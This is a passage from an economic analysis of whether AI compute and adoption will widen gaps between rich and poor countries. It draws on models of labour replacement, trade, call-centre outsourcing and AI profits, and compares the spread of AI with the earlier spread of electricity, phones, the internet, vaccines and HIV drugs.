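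Their three factors do not include compute separately. It affects adoption through the price of AI tools, which is high relative to local incomes, and through access to frontier models, which they regard as necessary. A country could get that access through a subscription, without owning any chips.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the work people now do in 141 countries overlaps with what frontier AI can do, without accounting for compute. Each occupation gets a score for the share of its tasks that AI could speed up or transform, and a country's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how many people do each job. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, has the highest exposure at 0.37, 2.6 times Burundi's 0.14. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of jobs in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where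 73% of workers are in farming.

A country highly exposed to AI could gain productivity, lose jobs or both, so exposure does not predict growth. More exposed countries do tend to use AI more. Murugan and colleagues found that exposure explains 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use per person and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's adoption rates. But once they account for national income and the share of office jobs, exposure explains almost none of the remaining variation.

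Jobs and income predict AI use well without any information on compute, which counts against the idea that a lack of local chips holds back AI use in most poorer countries. It doesn't rule the idea out, because richer countries also have more compute and Murugan and colleagues did not test income and compute against each other. Their data also lack China, Canada and Saudi Arabia, and they assume that a job such as software engineer involves the same tasks in San Francisco and New Delhi.

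AI could still affect some countries with few office jobs through the money that migrants send home. In Tajikistan, this money equalled nearly half of GDP in 2024, and most of it came from Russia. Tajikistan's own exposure to AI is in the bottom quarter of countries, but it rises to about the level of a country in the top quarter when Murugan and colleagues count the exposure of the countries where its migrants work.

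### If AI can replace most workers

None of these estimates covers a world in which AI does most of the work that people now do. Cerutti and colleagues state that their model leaves out the replacement of workers. Solow's model shows why it could matter so much. Suppose that chips can stand in for people, so that total output is

Y = A × K^α × (L + B × C)^(1−α),

where K is ordinary capital, L is the number of human workers, C is the number of chips, and B is the number of workers that one chip can replace.

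While B × C is small compared with L, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because machines need workers and a country cannot quickly add people. Once chips do most of the labor, a country can buy more of everything that production needs. Doubling both machines and chips then nearly doubles output, so returns stop diminishing. Economists call this an AK model. Kremer and colleagues note that such models can predict divergence, because a poor country no longer gets a higher return on investment than a rich one.

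A country's growth rate would then depend mainly on the share of output it invests. If each unit of capital and chips produces 0.3 units of output a year, and 5% of the capital and chips wear out each year, a country that invests 40% of its output grows by 7% a year, and one that invests 25% grows by 2.5%. The income ratio between them would keep doubling about every 15 years.

Current amounts of compute show how lopsided the effect could be. The United States has about 41 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people, and the world outside the United States and China has about 0.55. Purely for illustration, this section assumes that each H100-equivalent does the work of one person, half of the population works, and compute everywhere grows 2.5-fold a year.

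| | Workers that chips add, relative to the human workforce: now | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8% | 128% |
| World outside the United States and China | 0.1% | 1.7% |

If one chip equals one worker, chips would more than double the American workforce within three years and barely change the workforce elsewhere. That assumption could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and a chip may be worth far more in some jobs than in others. But the ratio of 75 between the two groups does not depend on the assumption.

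Wage differences could add to the imbalance. In Solow's model, capital flows to poor countries because machines are scarce there. But a machine that replaces a worker saves the most money where wages are highest, so investors would install it in rich countries first. Cerutti and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Alonso and colleagues, which found that robots can widen the gap between rich and poor countries. When robots replace unskilled workers, GDP in developing countries may even fall.

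Several things could keep the gap from growing without limit. Chips need energy, land, minerals and some human work, and if any of these stays scarce, returns to compute will diminish again. AI work would probably become cheaper than labour even in poor countries, so people there could buy more goods and services with the same money. Poorer countries could also rent chips abroad, although how many they could afford would depend on what their people still had to sell.

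## Who earns the income when the work is done by machines abroad?

Poorer countries pay for imports partly by selling labour abroad, either in goods such as clothes or as services, such as a call centre in Manila answering an American bank's customers. AI lets people in these countries buy expertise cheaply, but it also competes with what they sell, so a country can gain as a user of AI and lose as an exporter of labour. The income from the AI itself goes to the owners of the models, data centres and chips, wherever the users live.

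### One call-centre job

Suppose a foreign company pays a worker $6,000 a year to answer calls, then replaces the worker with an AI service that costs $1,500 a year.

| | Change in yearly income |
|---|---|
| Exporting country | −$6,000 |
| Foreign client | +$4,500 |
| Owners of models and compute | +$1,500 |

These changes add up to zero because so far money has only moved between groups. The world gains once the worker does something else. If the worker finds a local job at $4,000 and the AI uses $1,000 of electricity and hardware, the world is $3,000 better off, but the exporting country is still $2,000 worse off.

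A real country would probably lose more, because clients also pay for offices, managers and the outsourcing company's profit. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), Philippine outsourcing companies employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in $40 billion, or about $21,000 per worker. Part of that money goes to foreign owners.

AI also brings gains that offset the loss. The next table uses invented figures for a country that loses 1,000 of these jobs.

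| Change | Effect on residents | Effect on foreign currency |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 call-centre jobs end | −$6.0 million | −$6.0 million |
| 600 of the workers find local jobs at $4,000 | +$2.4 million | none |
| 100,000 people pay $9 a year for an assistant worth $39 to each | +$3.0 million | −$0.9 million |
| New exports that AI makes possible | +$0.6 million | +$0.6 million |
| Total | 0 | −$6.3 million |

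The gains equal the loss in total, but 400 people have no job while 100,000 others are each $30 better off. The country also has $6.3 million less foreign currency for fuel and medicine, so it must import less, borrow, or export more of something else, perhaps at a lower price.

### When exports buy less

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could worsen the terms of trade of countries whose main advantage is cheap labour, meaning that their exports would buy fewer imports, and could leave some of these countries poorer in absolute terms.

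In their model, a poorer country exports labour-intensive goods, and rich countries combine these with capital to make what everyone consumes. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α),

where K, L and α again stand for capital, labour and capital's share of income. Each worker earns (1 − α) × Y ÷ L. That wage is also the poorer country's terms of trade, because it gives the amount of consumer goods that one unit of exported labour buys.

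A labour-saving technology raises α, which has two effects. World output grows, which pushes wages up, but labour's share of it shrinks, which pushes them down. Wages fall when

K ÷ L < e^(1 ÷ (1 − α)).

When α is one-third, the threshold is about 4.5 in the model's units. The table shows the effect of raising α from one-third to 0.4, both below and above that threshold.

| World capital per worker | Change in world output | Change in wages |
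|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.7% | −5.7% |
| 10 | +16.6% | +4.9% |

In the first row, a country with only labour to sell loses 5.7% of its income while the world gets richer. A country that owns some capital loses less, and in this example it gains if it has more than about 45% of the world's average capital per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that some countries, such as China, have already changed enough to be among the winners. They apply the same reasoning to natural resources, where AI that saves energy could impoverish oil exporters.

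A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers when both live in its country. No government can do this across borders, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz consider domestic policy insufficient for countries that are worse off overall.

They also give a reason for optimism, which is that higher returns on capital encourage people to invest more, and the extra capital raises wages. If capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run return on capital stays the same, workers always gain in the end. This result may not hold if land or minerals are scarce, because the owners of those resources could take the gains, or if skilled workers gain at the expense of unskilled ones.

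The model shows that a country can lose, but not how likely that is, because ordinary statistics don't reveal where the world stands relative to the threshold. It also treats all raw labour as alike, although AI may change what workers can sell.

### Scarce experts and new exports

Cheap expertise may help most where experts are scarce. An AI system that reads scans in a district with no specialist doctor takes no local doctor's income, while in a rich country it would compete with people who already do the work. By this reasoning, a poor country could lose call-centre income and still gain overall, if AI supplies medical, teaching and engineering expertise that matters more to it than the lost exports.

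AI can also make workers in poorer countries more attractive to foreign clients. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, described in The Straits Times, found that customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and that the least experienced gained most. At the same wage, this cuts the labour cost of each problem by about 13%. That is much less than the 75% saving in the call-centre example, so such help protects the job only while the AI can't do it alone.

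Fortune (2026) reports research finding that an early AI feature for translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI may now be doing something similar for labour, since companies can hire across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. However, eBay sellers still owned their goods, while a worker whose job is speaking to customers has less to fall back on once software can do it too.

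### Call centres so far

Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such falls since 2009, and the latest was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

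This timing suggests that AI caused the fall but doesn't prove it. Companies hope to save money with AI. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25–50%.

Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of the workers who change jobs move up to technical support, software and similar work, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Call centres have also given women and young people in poorer countries their first formal jobs.

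The Philippines has so far done better. Its contact centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growing 3.7% to 1.68 million. Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said customer support would be "totally gone".

Both sets of figures can be right, because the Philippine industry can grow while the world total shrinks if companies in rich countries are moving their remaining calls to cheaper places, at least until there are few left to move. But the Philippine industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. The Straits Times notes that the old target would have needed growth of about 9.6% a year, so the cut may only correct an unrealistic target. American proposals to keep call centres at home could also discourage clients, regardless of AI's effect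 on the work.

Jamaica's outsourcing industry is trying to win back 10,000 jobs, according to *QA* (Sharma, 2026), an interview with the head of the country's largest outsourcing company. Countries can lose such jobs to competitors as well as to machines, so Jamaica's loss is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

A call costs $2–10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent, according to *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If price were the only factor, most of these jobs would already be gone. The post attributes the delay to technology that is not good enough yet and to customers who prefer people. Several companies dismissed their call-centre staff and soon rehired them. If the technology and customer preferences are the main obstacles, Philippine growth up to 2025 is weak evidence about 2028.

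Headcount is also an imperfect measure of export income. An outsourcing company could keep all its staff and still earn less, because clients can threaten to switch to AI when they negotiate prices. The $40 billion in Philippine revenue shows no collapse by the end of 2025, but that figure predates the spread of AI agents in 2026.

### When local businesses import AI

Poorer countries can lose income even on work they never exported. An accounting firm in São Paulo that uses a foreign AI agent still has Brazilian customers, but part of what they pay now leaves the country. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which both exporters and local services can use foreign AI in this way.

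His figures for Brazil come from accounts for 2014, before generative AI. Households spend about 36% of their money on tradable goods and services, 35% on local services that agents could partly provide, and 28% on work such as care, which he assumes needs people. Payments for tasks make up about 49% of revenue in those local services. If foreign agents did half of these tasks, about a quarter of that revenue, or 8.7% of all household spending, would go abroad.

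Brazil would have to pay this bill out of its tradable production. Each $100 of spending, which used to require $36.40 of tradables, would now require about $45.10. If tradable production stayed the same, national income would fall by 19%. Preventing that fall would take 24% more tradable production.

Consumption would fall much less than income, because AI makes the services cheaper. In Levy Yeyati's equations, Brazilians could consume as much as before if the agents cost less than about 18% of what local workers charge for the same tasks. At 25%, the ratio in the call-centre example, income would fall by 19% and consumption by about 3%.

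These results assume that wages have already reached the lowest level workers will accept, so people whom AI replaces lose paid hours. If wages could fall further, people would move to other work, and Levy Yeyati finds cases in which consumption never falls. His model does not determine how many tasks agents will take over, so it cannot forecast what will happen in Brazil.

Whether imported AI agents raise a country's output depends largely on how the supplier and the buyer divide the cost saving. In the Brazilian case, if the supplier keeps more than about 15% of the saving, using more agents in local services can reduce the country's output, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66%, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the agents. A government might therefore welcome imported AI in export industries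 but bargain hard over its price in local ones.

That bargaining can get harder over time. As fewer local people do the work, the country loses the skills it would need to return to human labour, so suppliers can charge more when they renew contracts. A rival supplier limits the increase if customers can switch easily.

### Gains that stay with a few people

Even when a country gains as a whole, many of its workers may not. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a typical Latin American economy in which half of the workers have informal jobs, without legal protection or social insurance. In the model, only formal companies use AI, and they import it.

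The outcome depends on how easily companies can replace workers with AI, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulate a 1% fall in the price of AI at an elasticity of 1.5, where AI tends to replace formal workers, and at 0.8, where it tends to make them more useful.

| Over five years | AI replaces workers (1.5) | AI complements workers (0.8) |
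|---|---|---|
| Formal work | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Informal work | Rises | Rises |
| Average wage | Rises | Rises nearly four times as much |
| Overall gain in welfare | 0.04% | 0.52% |

When AI replaces formal workers, some of them move to informal jobs. A bank clerk who becomes a street trader loses sick pay and a pension, and the government loses tax revenue. Unemployment insurance may not help for long, because it usually covers only formal workers. The national average still improves, since formal companies produce more and households spend part of the extra income on informal services.

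The model probably understates the harm to these people. It treats the whole country as one household and assumes that formal and informal work pay the same, so it cannot show who loses. In the model, formal jobs shrink only when the elasticity is above about 1.35, and nobody has measured that elasticity for AI in Latin America. Its welfare estimates are also hard to reconcile with its other results, because they count formal workers' income as a 0.15% loss although wages rise far more than formal hours fall.

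Foreign debt falls in both of these simulations because AI helps exporters, and their extra sales cover its cost. Levy Yeyati's results are more pessimistic, largely because he allows AI agents to work in local services, which earn no foreign currency.

Digital access also limits who gains from AI. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2024 that AI could make about 17 million jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean more productive, but that the people doing them lack adequate digital access.

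### Who keeps the profits

The $1,500 in the call-centre example passes through several companies. The application's developer pays for a model, the model's owner pays for a data centre, and the data centre's owner pays for chips and electricity. Chip makers have so far kept a great deal of such spending. Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, and 74.9% of it remained after the cost of making its products, according to company accounts quoted by The Primer Desk, an anonymous investment site. Nvidia therefore kept about $61 billion after those costs, one and a half times what the Philippine outsourcing industry took in during all of 2025.

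Nvidia's suppliers also have high gross margins. A July 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu put them at 66% for TSMC and 75–85% for the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory. Much of this income therefore goes to Taiwan and South Korea. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts had raised their forecasts of Micron's 2027 revenue from its main kind of memory by 50% since March.

Counted differently, most of the profit goes to companies closer to the customer. Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, estimates that applications get 40% of the gross profit, companies that rent out chips 28%, and companies that run models for others 24%. These figures are before depreciation, the yearly cost of chips losing value. Companies that rent out chips must spend much of their share on hardware, which is why Huxiu can describe the same business as barely profitable.

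Model developers may be earning a growing share of the income. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in May that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $44 billion since the start of the year. They also think that users get a very large return on what they pay. Some of the profits may not last, however. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment company Apollo, warns that investors, rather than customers, are funding them, as Mark (2026) reports. Slok estimates that chip and equipment makers have margins of 41%.

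Competition could also erode these profits. Nicolas (2026) accepts in *The moat is moot* that the price of any given AI ability is falling quickly and that open models compete with private ones. But he expects the leading developers to keep earning because customers pay for the newest model rather than last year's. Memory makers are more exposed because they have a history of building too many factories when prices are high.

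Poorer countries would gain from such competition only as users of AI. If it cut the price of the call-centre service from $1,500 to $150, the owners of models and compute would earn $1,350 less, and the foreign client would save $5,850 instead of $4,500. The exporting country would still lose its $6,000, and the lower price would make many more similar jobs worth replacing.

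## What happened to earlier gaps in electricity, phones, the internet and vaccines?

Rich countries also got electricity, telephones, the internet and modern medicines first. Poorer countries waited about a year for plentiful COVID-19 vaccines, while hundreds of millions of people are still waiting for electricity after more than a century. How long people waited depended mostly on what it cost to reach one more person and whether anybody was willing to pay.

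### Electricity

The first public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Private utilities then wired the cities, where customers lived close together, but mostly did not serve the countryside. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity. The federal government began making low-interest loans to farmers' cooperatives, which built their own lines, and within twenty years nearly all farms had electricity.

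Poorer countries have faced the same problem with less money. A utility has to pay for power stations, lines and poles before it earns anything, and a village of poor households may never use enough electricity to cover the cost of reaching it. According to ESMAP's *Access to Electricity*, part of the official 2026 report on the UN's energy goal, 655 million people had no electricity in 2024, 563 million of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. The International Energy Agency's *Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark* (2025) gives a higher total. The agency doesn't count people as having access if their only supply is a solar lantern or a very small panel, which may explain part of the difference.

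The electricity gap has closed quickly in some places. In Central and Southern Asia, the number of rural people without electricity fell from 383 million in 2010 to 16 million in 2024, as utilities extended the grid and incomes rose. Africa has connected 453 million people since 2010, according to SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030*, but population growth has offset almost all of this gain. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the number of people without power fell only from 565 million in 2010 to 563 million in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, about 42 million people a year gained access there, while the population grew by 38 million a year. At that pace, the region would need about 130 years to connect everyone.

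Many of these people live close to a power line but can't afford the connection fee or the wiring inside the house. Large-scale funding could change this. The World Bank and the African Development Bank have pledged $53 billion to a programme that aims to connect 300 million Africans by 2030, or about $180 per person. The IEA puts the cost of universal access in Africa at $15 billion a year, according to e-mc2.gr's *$15bn a year needed to reach universal electricity access in Africa*. That is roughly 1.5% of what companies now spend each year on AI chips and data centres.

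Even people who get a connection may use very little electricity. Americans used about 12,835 kilowatt-hours (kWh) each in 2024, according to World Bank data in *US Per Capita Electricity Use Has Quietly Retreated to 2005 Levels* (2026). Engineering News' *Africa's flatlining electricity trajectory requires urgent intervention* (2024) gives the African average for 2023 as 530 kWh, or only 190 kWh without South Africa. An American uses about 68 times as much as an African outside South Africa. AI compute is more unequal than electricity, because its ratio of 75 compares the United States with a group that includes rich countries such as Germany and Japan.

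The IEA found that the share of people with electricity in Sub-Saharan Africa rose from about 30% to 50% between 2012 and 2024, but average use per connected household fell by about a quarter. If household size stayed the same, home use per person in the population rose by only about 25%, although the share of people with a connection grew by two-thirds. Electricity prices in many countries rose faster than incomes. New customers were also poorer, and their use stayed low even several years after they were connected. Many bought small solar systems that cannot run much. According to Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected*, newly connected households often use less than 50 kWh per person a year. An AI chip running at full load uses 50 kWh in about two days.

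Richer countries use more electricity almost without exception. Energy for Growth Hub's *Higher-Income Low-Energy Countries Don't Exist in Africa Either* (2025) puts the R² between income and electricity use in African countries at 0.80, which means the two are closely correlated. This doesn't show which one causes the other. The IEA's figures on new customers suggest that a connection alone does little for people who can't afford appliances and have few ways to earn money with the power.

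### Phones

Landlines spread much as electricity did, because each customer needed a wire. In many poor countries a state-owned company had a monopoly, and people waited years for a line or never got one.

A mobile network doesn't need a wire to each customer. One mast serves everyone within a few kilometres, so its cost is spread over thousands of people and an extra customer costs the company very little. Customers also pay for part of the equipment by buying their own phones. Prepaid credit let companies serve people with irregular incomes and no bank account, because customers paid small sums in advance and the company never had to collect a debt. Once governments had licensed competing operators, private companies could make money even in very poor countries, and they paid for most of the networks.

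Most broadband subscriptions in Africa are still wireless. The continent had 2 million wired and 51 million wireless subscriptions in 2012, and 7 million wired and 448 million wireless by 2021, according to figures cited in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Roodman, 2024). The ITU (2026), the UN's agency for digital technologies, reports that 84% of people aged ten and over worldwide now own a mobile phone, compared with 57% in low-income countries.

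In 2007 the Kenyan company Safaricom started M-Pesa, which lets customers store and send money by phone. A customer hands cash to a local shopkeeper, gets a balance on the phone, and sends it by text message to someone who can collect cash elsewhere. *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries* (Hjort and Tian, 2025) reviews 153 studies, including the best-known one on M-Pesa's effects, by Jack and Suri. They compared households before and after they gained access, and found that mobile money cut consumption poverty (the share of people whose spending is below the poverty line) by 2 percentage points. It also helped people cope when their income suddenly fell, and the poorest quarter gained most.

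Kenya benefited from M-Pesa without making the hardware. The service ran on imported phones and network equipment, but it was designed for Kenyans who had no bank account.

A trial in the Philippines provides stronger evidence on networks in general, because Blumenstock and colleagues randomly chose which rural places got a phone mast. Household incomes rose by 17% in the places that got one, partly because people found work outside the village. In Tanzania, Roessler and colleagues randomly assigned women to receive a smartphone, a basic phone or cash. Smartphones raised household spending per person by 20%, about three times the effect of a basic phone and 3.6 times the effect of cash.

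Free data had much less effect. Suri and Bhattacharya gave it to poor Kenyans who owned a suitable phone but had not used mobile data in the previous year. The recipients used somewhat more data, but their employment and spending did not change significantly. This suggests that giving free access to people who have chosen not to buy it is a weak policy, and the same could be true of free AI subscriptions. The result doesn't contradict the Tanzanian one, because these people may have had the least use for the internet.

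### The internet

Universities and companies in rich countries got the internet first. Poorer countries had few landlines to carry it, and African networks depended on old undersea cables and satellite links with little capacity. New cables and mobile broadband removed much of that obstacle after 2009. Hjort and Tian cite an estimate that the internet will reach saturation about three times as fast as steam power and electricity did.

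In 2026, 6.3 billion people are online, or 76% of the world, but ITU's figures show wide gaps between countries:

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged ten and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% | at least 1.7 |
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% | 2.9 |
| People within range of a 5G network | 86% | 4% | 22 |
| Mobile data per subscription each month | 20 gigabytes | 3.4 gigabytes | 5.9 |

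The 32% estimate for internet use in low-income countries is higher than the World Bank's figure of about a quarter, but by either estimate most people there are offline. The gap between high-income and low-income countries is wider in the amount of internet use than in the share of people online. Assuming one mobile subscription per user, people in high-income countries use about 17 times as much mobile data per head as people in low-income ones. AI use has shown the same pattern so far.

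Price explains part of the remaining gap. The median mobile data package costs 1.2% of national income per head worldwide but 6.1% in the least developed countries, a UN category that includes Ethiopia. The usual target is 2%. The 6.1% share is about nine times what the $9-a-year AI assistant would take up in Ethiopia.

### Submarine cables and jobs

The best-known evidence that better internet creates jobs in Africa comes from Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*. Ten submarine cables reached the African coast between 2009 and 2012. Hjort and Poulsen compared people who lived within about 560 metres of a fibre-optic line on land with people who lived further away, up to about 11 kilometres. Their estimate of the effect is

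(employment near a line after the cable − before) − (employment further away after the cable − before).

This difference-in-differences design assumes that employment would have changed by the same amount in both places if no cable had arrived. In three sets of surveys covering 12 countries, Hjort and Poulsen found that fast internet raised the share of people in work by 4.6, 7.7 and 2.2 percentage points. Most of the new jobs were skilled, although people with little schooling gained about as much as others.

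Roodman reanalysed the data and found that most of the effect disappears. The 560-metre boundary has no clear technical basis, since most Africans get broadband from masts that reach much further. Some people near a line also live in what he calls "digital flyover country", where the cable passes by without a connection point. In one set of surveys, the places Hjort and Poulsen counted as connected had less 3G coverage in 2014 than their comparison places. Roodman widened both the connected and comparison zones, which matched the coverage maps much better.

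| Analysis | Average gain in employment (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original results | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| With corrected data and locations | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| With wider zones | 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.7 |

The last row is consistent with no effect and with a gain of nearly 2 points. Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, had earlier reproduced most of the original results from the published data and code. This shows that the calculations were mostly sound, but not whether 560 metres was the right boundary.

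Other studies also support the case that connections raise incomes. Hjort and Tian's review describes some that tracked the spread of mobile coverage, including one by Bahia and colleagues, who found that mobile broadband raised household spending in Nigeria by about 6%. Hjort co-wrote both the cable study and the review, but the randomised trial in the Philippines supports the same conclusion. Fast internet seems to work best alongside other infrastructure. Mensah and Traore found that it attracted foreign investment in finance and technology mainly in African countries with reliable electricity.

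### COVID-19 vaccines

In April 2020, before any vaccine existed, four international health organisations set up COVAX to buy vaccines for the whole world. It covered 193 countries and aimed to secure each one enough early doses for up to half its population. Donors paid for the doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, according to Itad's *Evaluating the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccine delivery by the COVAX initiative*, but delivered its billionth in January 2022.

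COVAX began without cash reserves, so it could sign few early contracts with manufacturers, according to the South African business site Bizcommunity. Rich governments had already reserved much of the supply. COVAX then lost its intended main supplier in April 2021, when India stopped the Serum Institute of India from exporting vaccines during a severe outbreak, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths*. Large deliveries arrived only in the third quarter of that year. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), an independent review, also attributes the shortage before 2022 mainly to reliance on a single source.

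Vaccine supply overtook demand in 2022, when rich countries donated large numbers of doses and COVAX renegotiated its contracts to avoid waste. Donors raised $4.8 billion for vaccines that year, but more than half of it was still unspent a year later (Usher, 2023, *Gavi donors to decide on fate of billions in unspent COVID dollars*). The money would have been far more useful in 2020, when it could have secured earlier doses.

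The gap in vaccination persisted even when doses were plentiful. By May 2023, 66% of people worldwide had completed their first course, but only 27% in low-income countries had, according to ReliefWeb's *COVID-19 Vaccine Delivery Partnership Final Situation Report* (2023). Health services there had to find staff and refrigerators, and to persuade people who no longer felt in much danger. COVAX supplied 74% of the doses that low-income countries received. Researchers who compared the actual death toll with a model of a world without vaccines estimate that COVAX doses helped to avert 2.7 million deaths.

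### HIV drugs

Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of three drugs in 1996, and the disease was no longer almost always fatal for patients who could get them. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000, which almost no one in Africa could afford. The pills were cheap to make, but patents kept the price high.

India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so Indian companies could legally copy HIV drugs. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the combination for about $350 a year, a cut of more than 96%. Competition later pushed the price below $100. Many patients and health ministries still could not afford it, and donors paid for most of the treatment through the Global Fund, which started work in 2002, and PEPFAR, an American programme that began in 2003. By 2024 more than 30 million people were on treatment, but millions of people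 in Africa had died before the drugs arrived.

Patients need the pills for life, so the benefit lasts only as long as someone pays. When the American government froze foreign aid in January 2025, clinics in several African countries cut back or closed.

### Which of these does AI compute resemble?

No single case matches compute in every respect. The table compares the features that did most to decide how long poorer countries waited.

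| | Electricity | Mobile phones and internet | COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 | HIV drugs | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed first | Very high | High, but shared by many users | Moderate | Low | Very high |
| Delivery at a distance | Only by wire | Yes, with local masts | By refrigerated shipment | By ordinary shipment | Yes, over the internet |
| Price | Rose faster than income in many African countries | Falling | Mattered less than a place in the queue | Fell by over 96% | Falling for a given ability, but chip rents rose in 2026 |
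| Who went first in a shortage | Cities | Cities | Buyers with early contracts, and countries with factories | Patients in rich countries | Buyers with money, contracts and export licences |
| Replacement | After decades | Phones, every few years | Occasional boosters | Daily pills | Chips, every few years |

Electricity is the closest match for a country that wants its own data centres, because somebody has to spend a great deal of money before the first user pays. A country that only wants to use AI is more like a new mobile internet user. Anyone in Lagos with a phone and a signal can use a data centre in Virginia, whereas a power station in Virginia can't supply Lagos. This is the best reason to expect AI to spread much faster than electricity did, and in numbers of users it already has. The history of the internet also suggests that people in poorer countries will use AI lightly for a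 long time, because the cost of each extra hour matters more to them.

Mobile phones brought one advantage that remote AI does not. A phone company has to build masts where its customers live, so it hires local people and pays local taxes, and the government can regulate it. An AI company can serve the same customers without an office in the country.

The HIV case is encouraging for AI models but not for chips. An open-weight model is like an unpatented drug, because anyone may copy it and competition between providers pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. AI chips would be hard to copy even without patents, because so few companies can run the factories that make them. A government therefore can't get cheap chips by licensing a local company to make them, which is in effect what India did with HIV drugs.

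The chip shortage looks most like the vaccine shortage COVAX faced in 2021. Buyers who paid early are getting their orders first, governments restrict exports, and most buyers depend on one manufacturer. But the vaccine shortage was bound to end within a couple of years, since each person needed only a few doses and rich countries soon had more than they could use. Demand for AI has no such limit, especially now that companies use agents, so rich buyers might not have surplus chips to give away for a long time.

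A delay in getting chips usually does less harm than a delay in getting vaccines, because people died when doses came late.

Chips also lose their value much faster than power lines, which may last forty years. If prices kept falling at the usual rate, a donor who waited five years could buy four times as much computing power for the same money. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a country with 1% of it that bought nothing more would have about 0.06% after three years. Its old chips would still be useful, but it would have to keep buying to maintain its share.

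The leaders also have to keep buying chips, so their lead is less permanent than a lead in electricity. If American companies stopped buying chips and everyone else's stock kept growing at the same pace, the rest of the world would catch up in about a year. No country could lose a hundred years' head start in building a power grid that quickly. Owning today's chips would therefore create the lock-in that pessimists fear only if the owners earned enough from them to keep outbidding everyone else for the next generation.

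## Could poorer countries host AI data centres of their own?

Countries with many low-paid workers have earned foreign currency from call centres. A country with cheap electricity might do the same by renting out computing time. If enough poorer countries could do this, AI compute would become less concentrated, and the second step of the argument, that today's holders will keep it, would look weaker.

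In the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) built the first formal model of trade in compute and found that several developing countries could produce compute cheaply but few could sell it abroad.

### What an hour of computing costs

The product in Lokshin's model is a GPU-hour, which is an hour's work by one AI chip. Its cost has three parts:

cost of a GPU-hour = hardware + electricity + data-centre building.

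Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of producing AI compute, with the price of chips spread over their working life. Chips cost much the same everywhere, so only the remaining 10% depends on where the data centre is. Production costs therefore differ by only 12–20% between countries.

Lokshin then adds two costs of selling abroad, the first of which is delay. Economists often treat shipping costs as if part of the cargo melted on the way, so the seller has to send more than arrives. Lokshin treats the time data spend travelling in the same way. Delay affects inference, where a user is waiting for an answer, but not training, which companies can do anywhere.

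The second is a premium for distrust. A buyer may worry about a host's courts, data laws or alliances, and will use that host only if it is cheap enough to make up for the worry. The premium depends on both countries, since two buyers can view the same host differently. In simplified form,

price to the buyer = cost × (1 + delay) × (1 + distrust).

The next table uses invented figures for a training job, so delay is zero. It assumes a 10% distrust premium for foreign hosts.

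| Host | Hardware | Electricity and building | Production cost | Price to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own country | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100.00 |
| Country where power and buildings cost half as much | $90 | $5 | $95 | $104.50 |
| Country where they cost twice as much | $90 | $20 | $110 | $121.00 |

The second country has very cheap power but loses the sale because of modest distrust. It would win the sale only if the premium were below about 5%.

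### Results for 85 countries

Lokshin used data on electricity prices, temperatures, internet delays between countries, and ratings of the rule of law in the model. Where governments subsidise electricity, he used the unsubsidised price, because somebody still has to pay the difference. In the model, several developing countries were among the cheapest producers, but they lost nearly all their exports once he added distrust among buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

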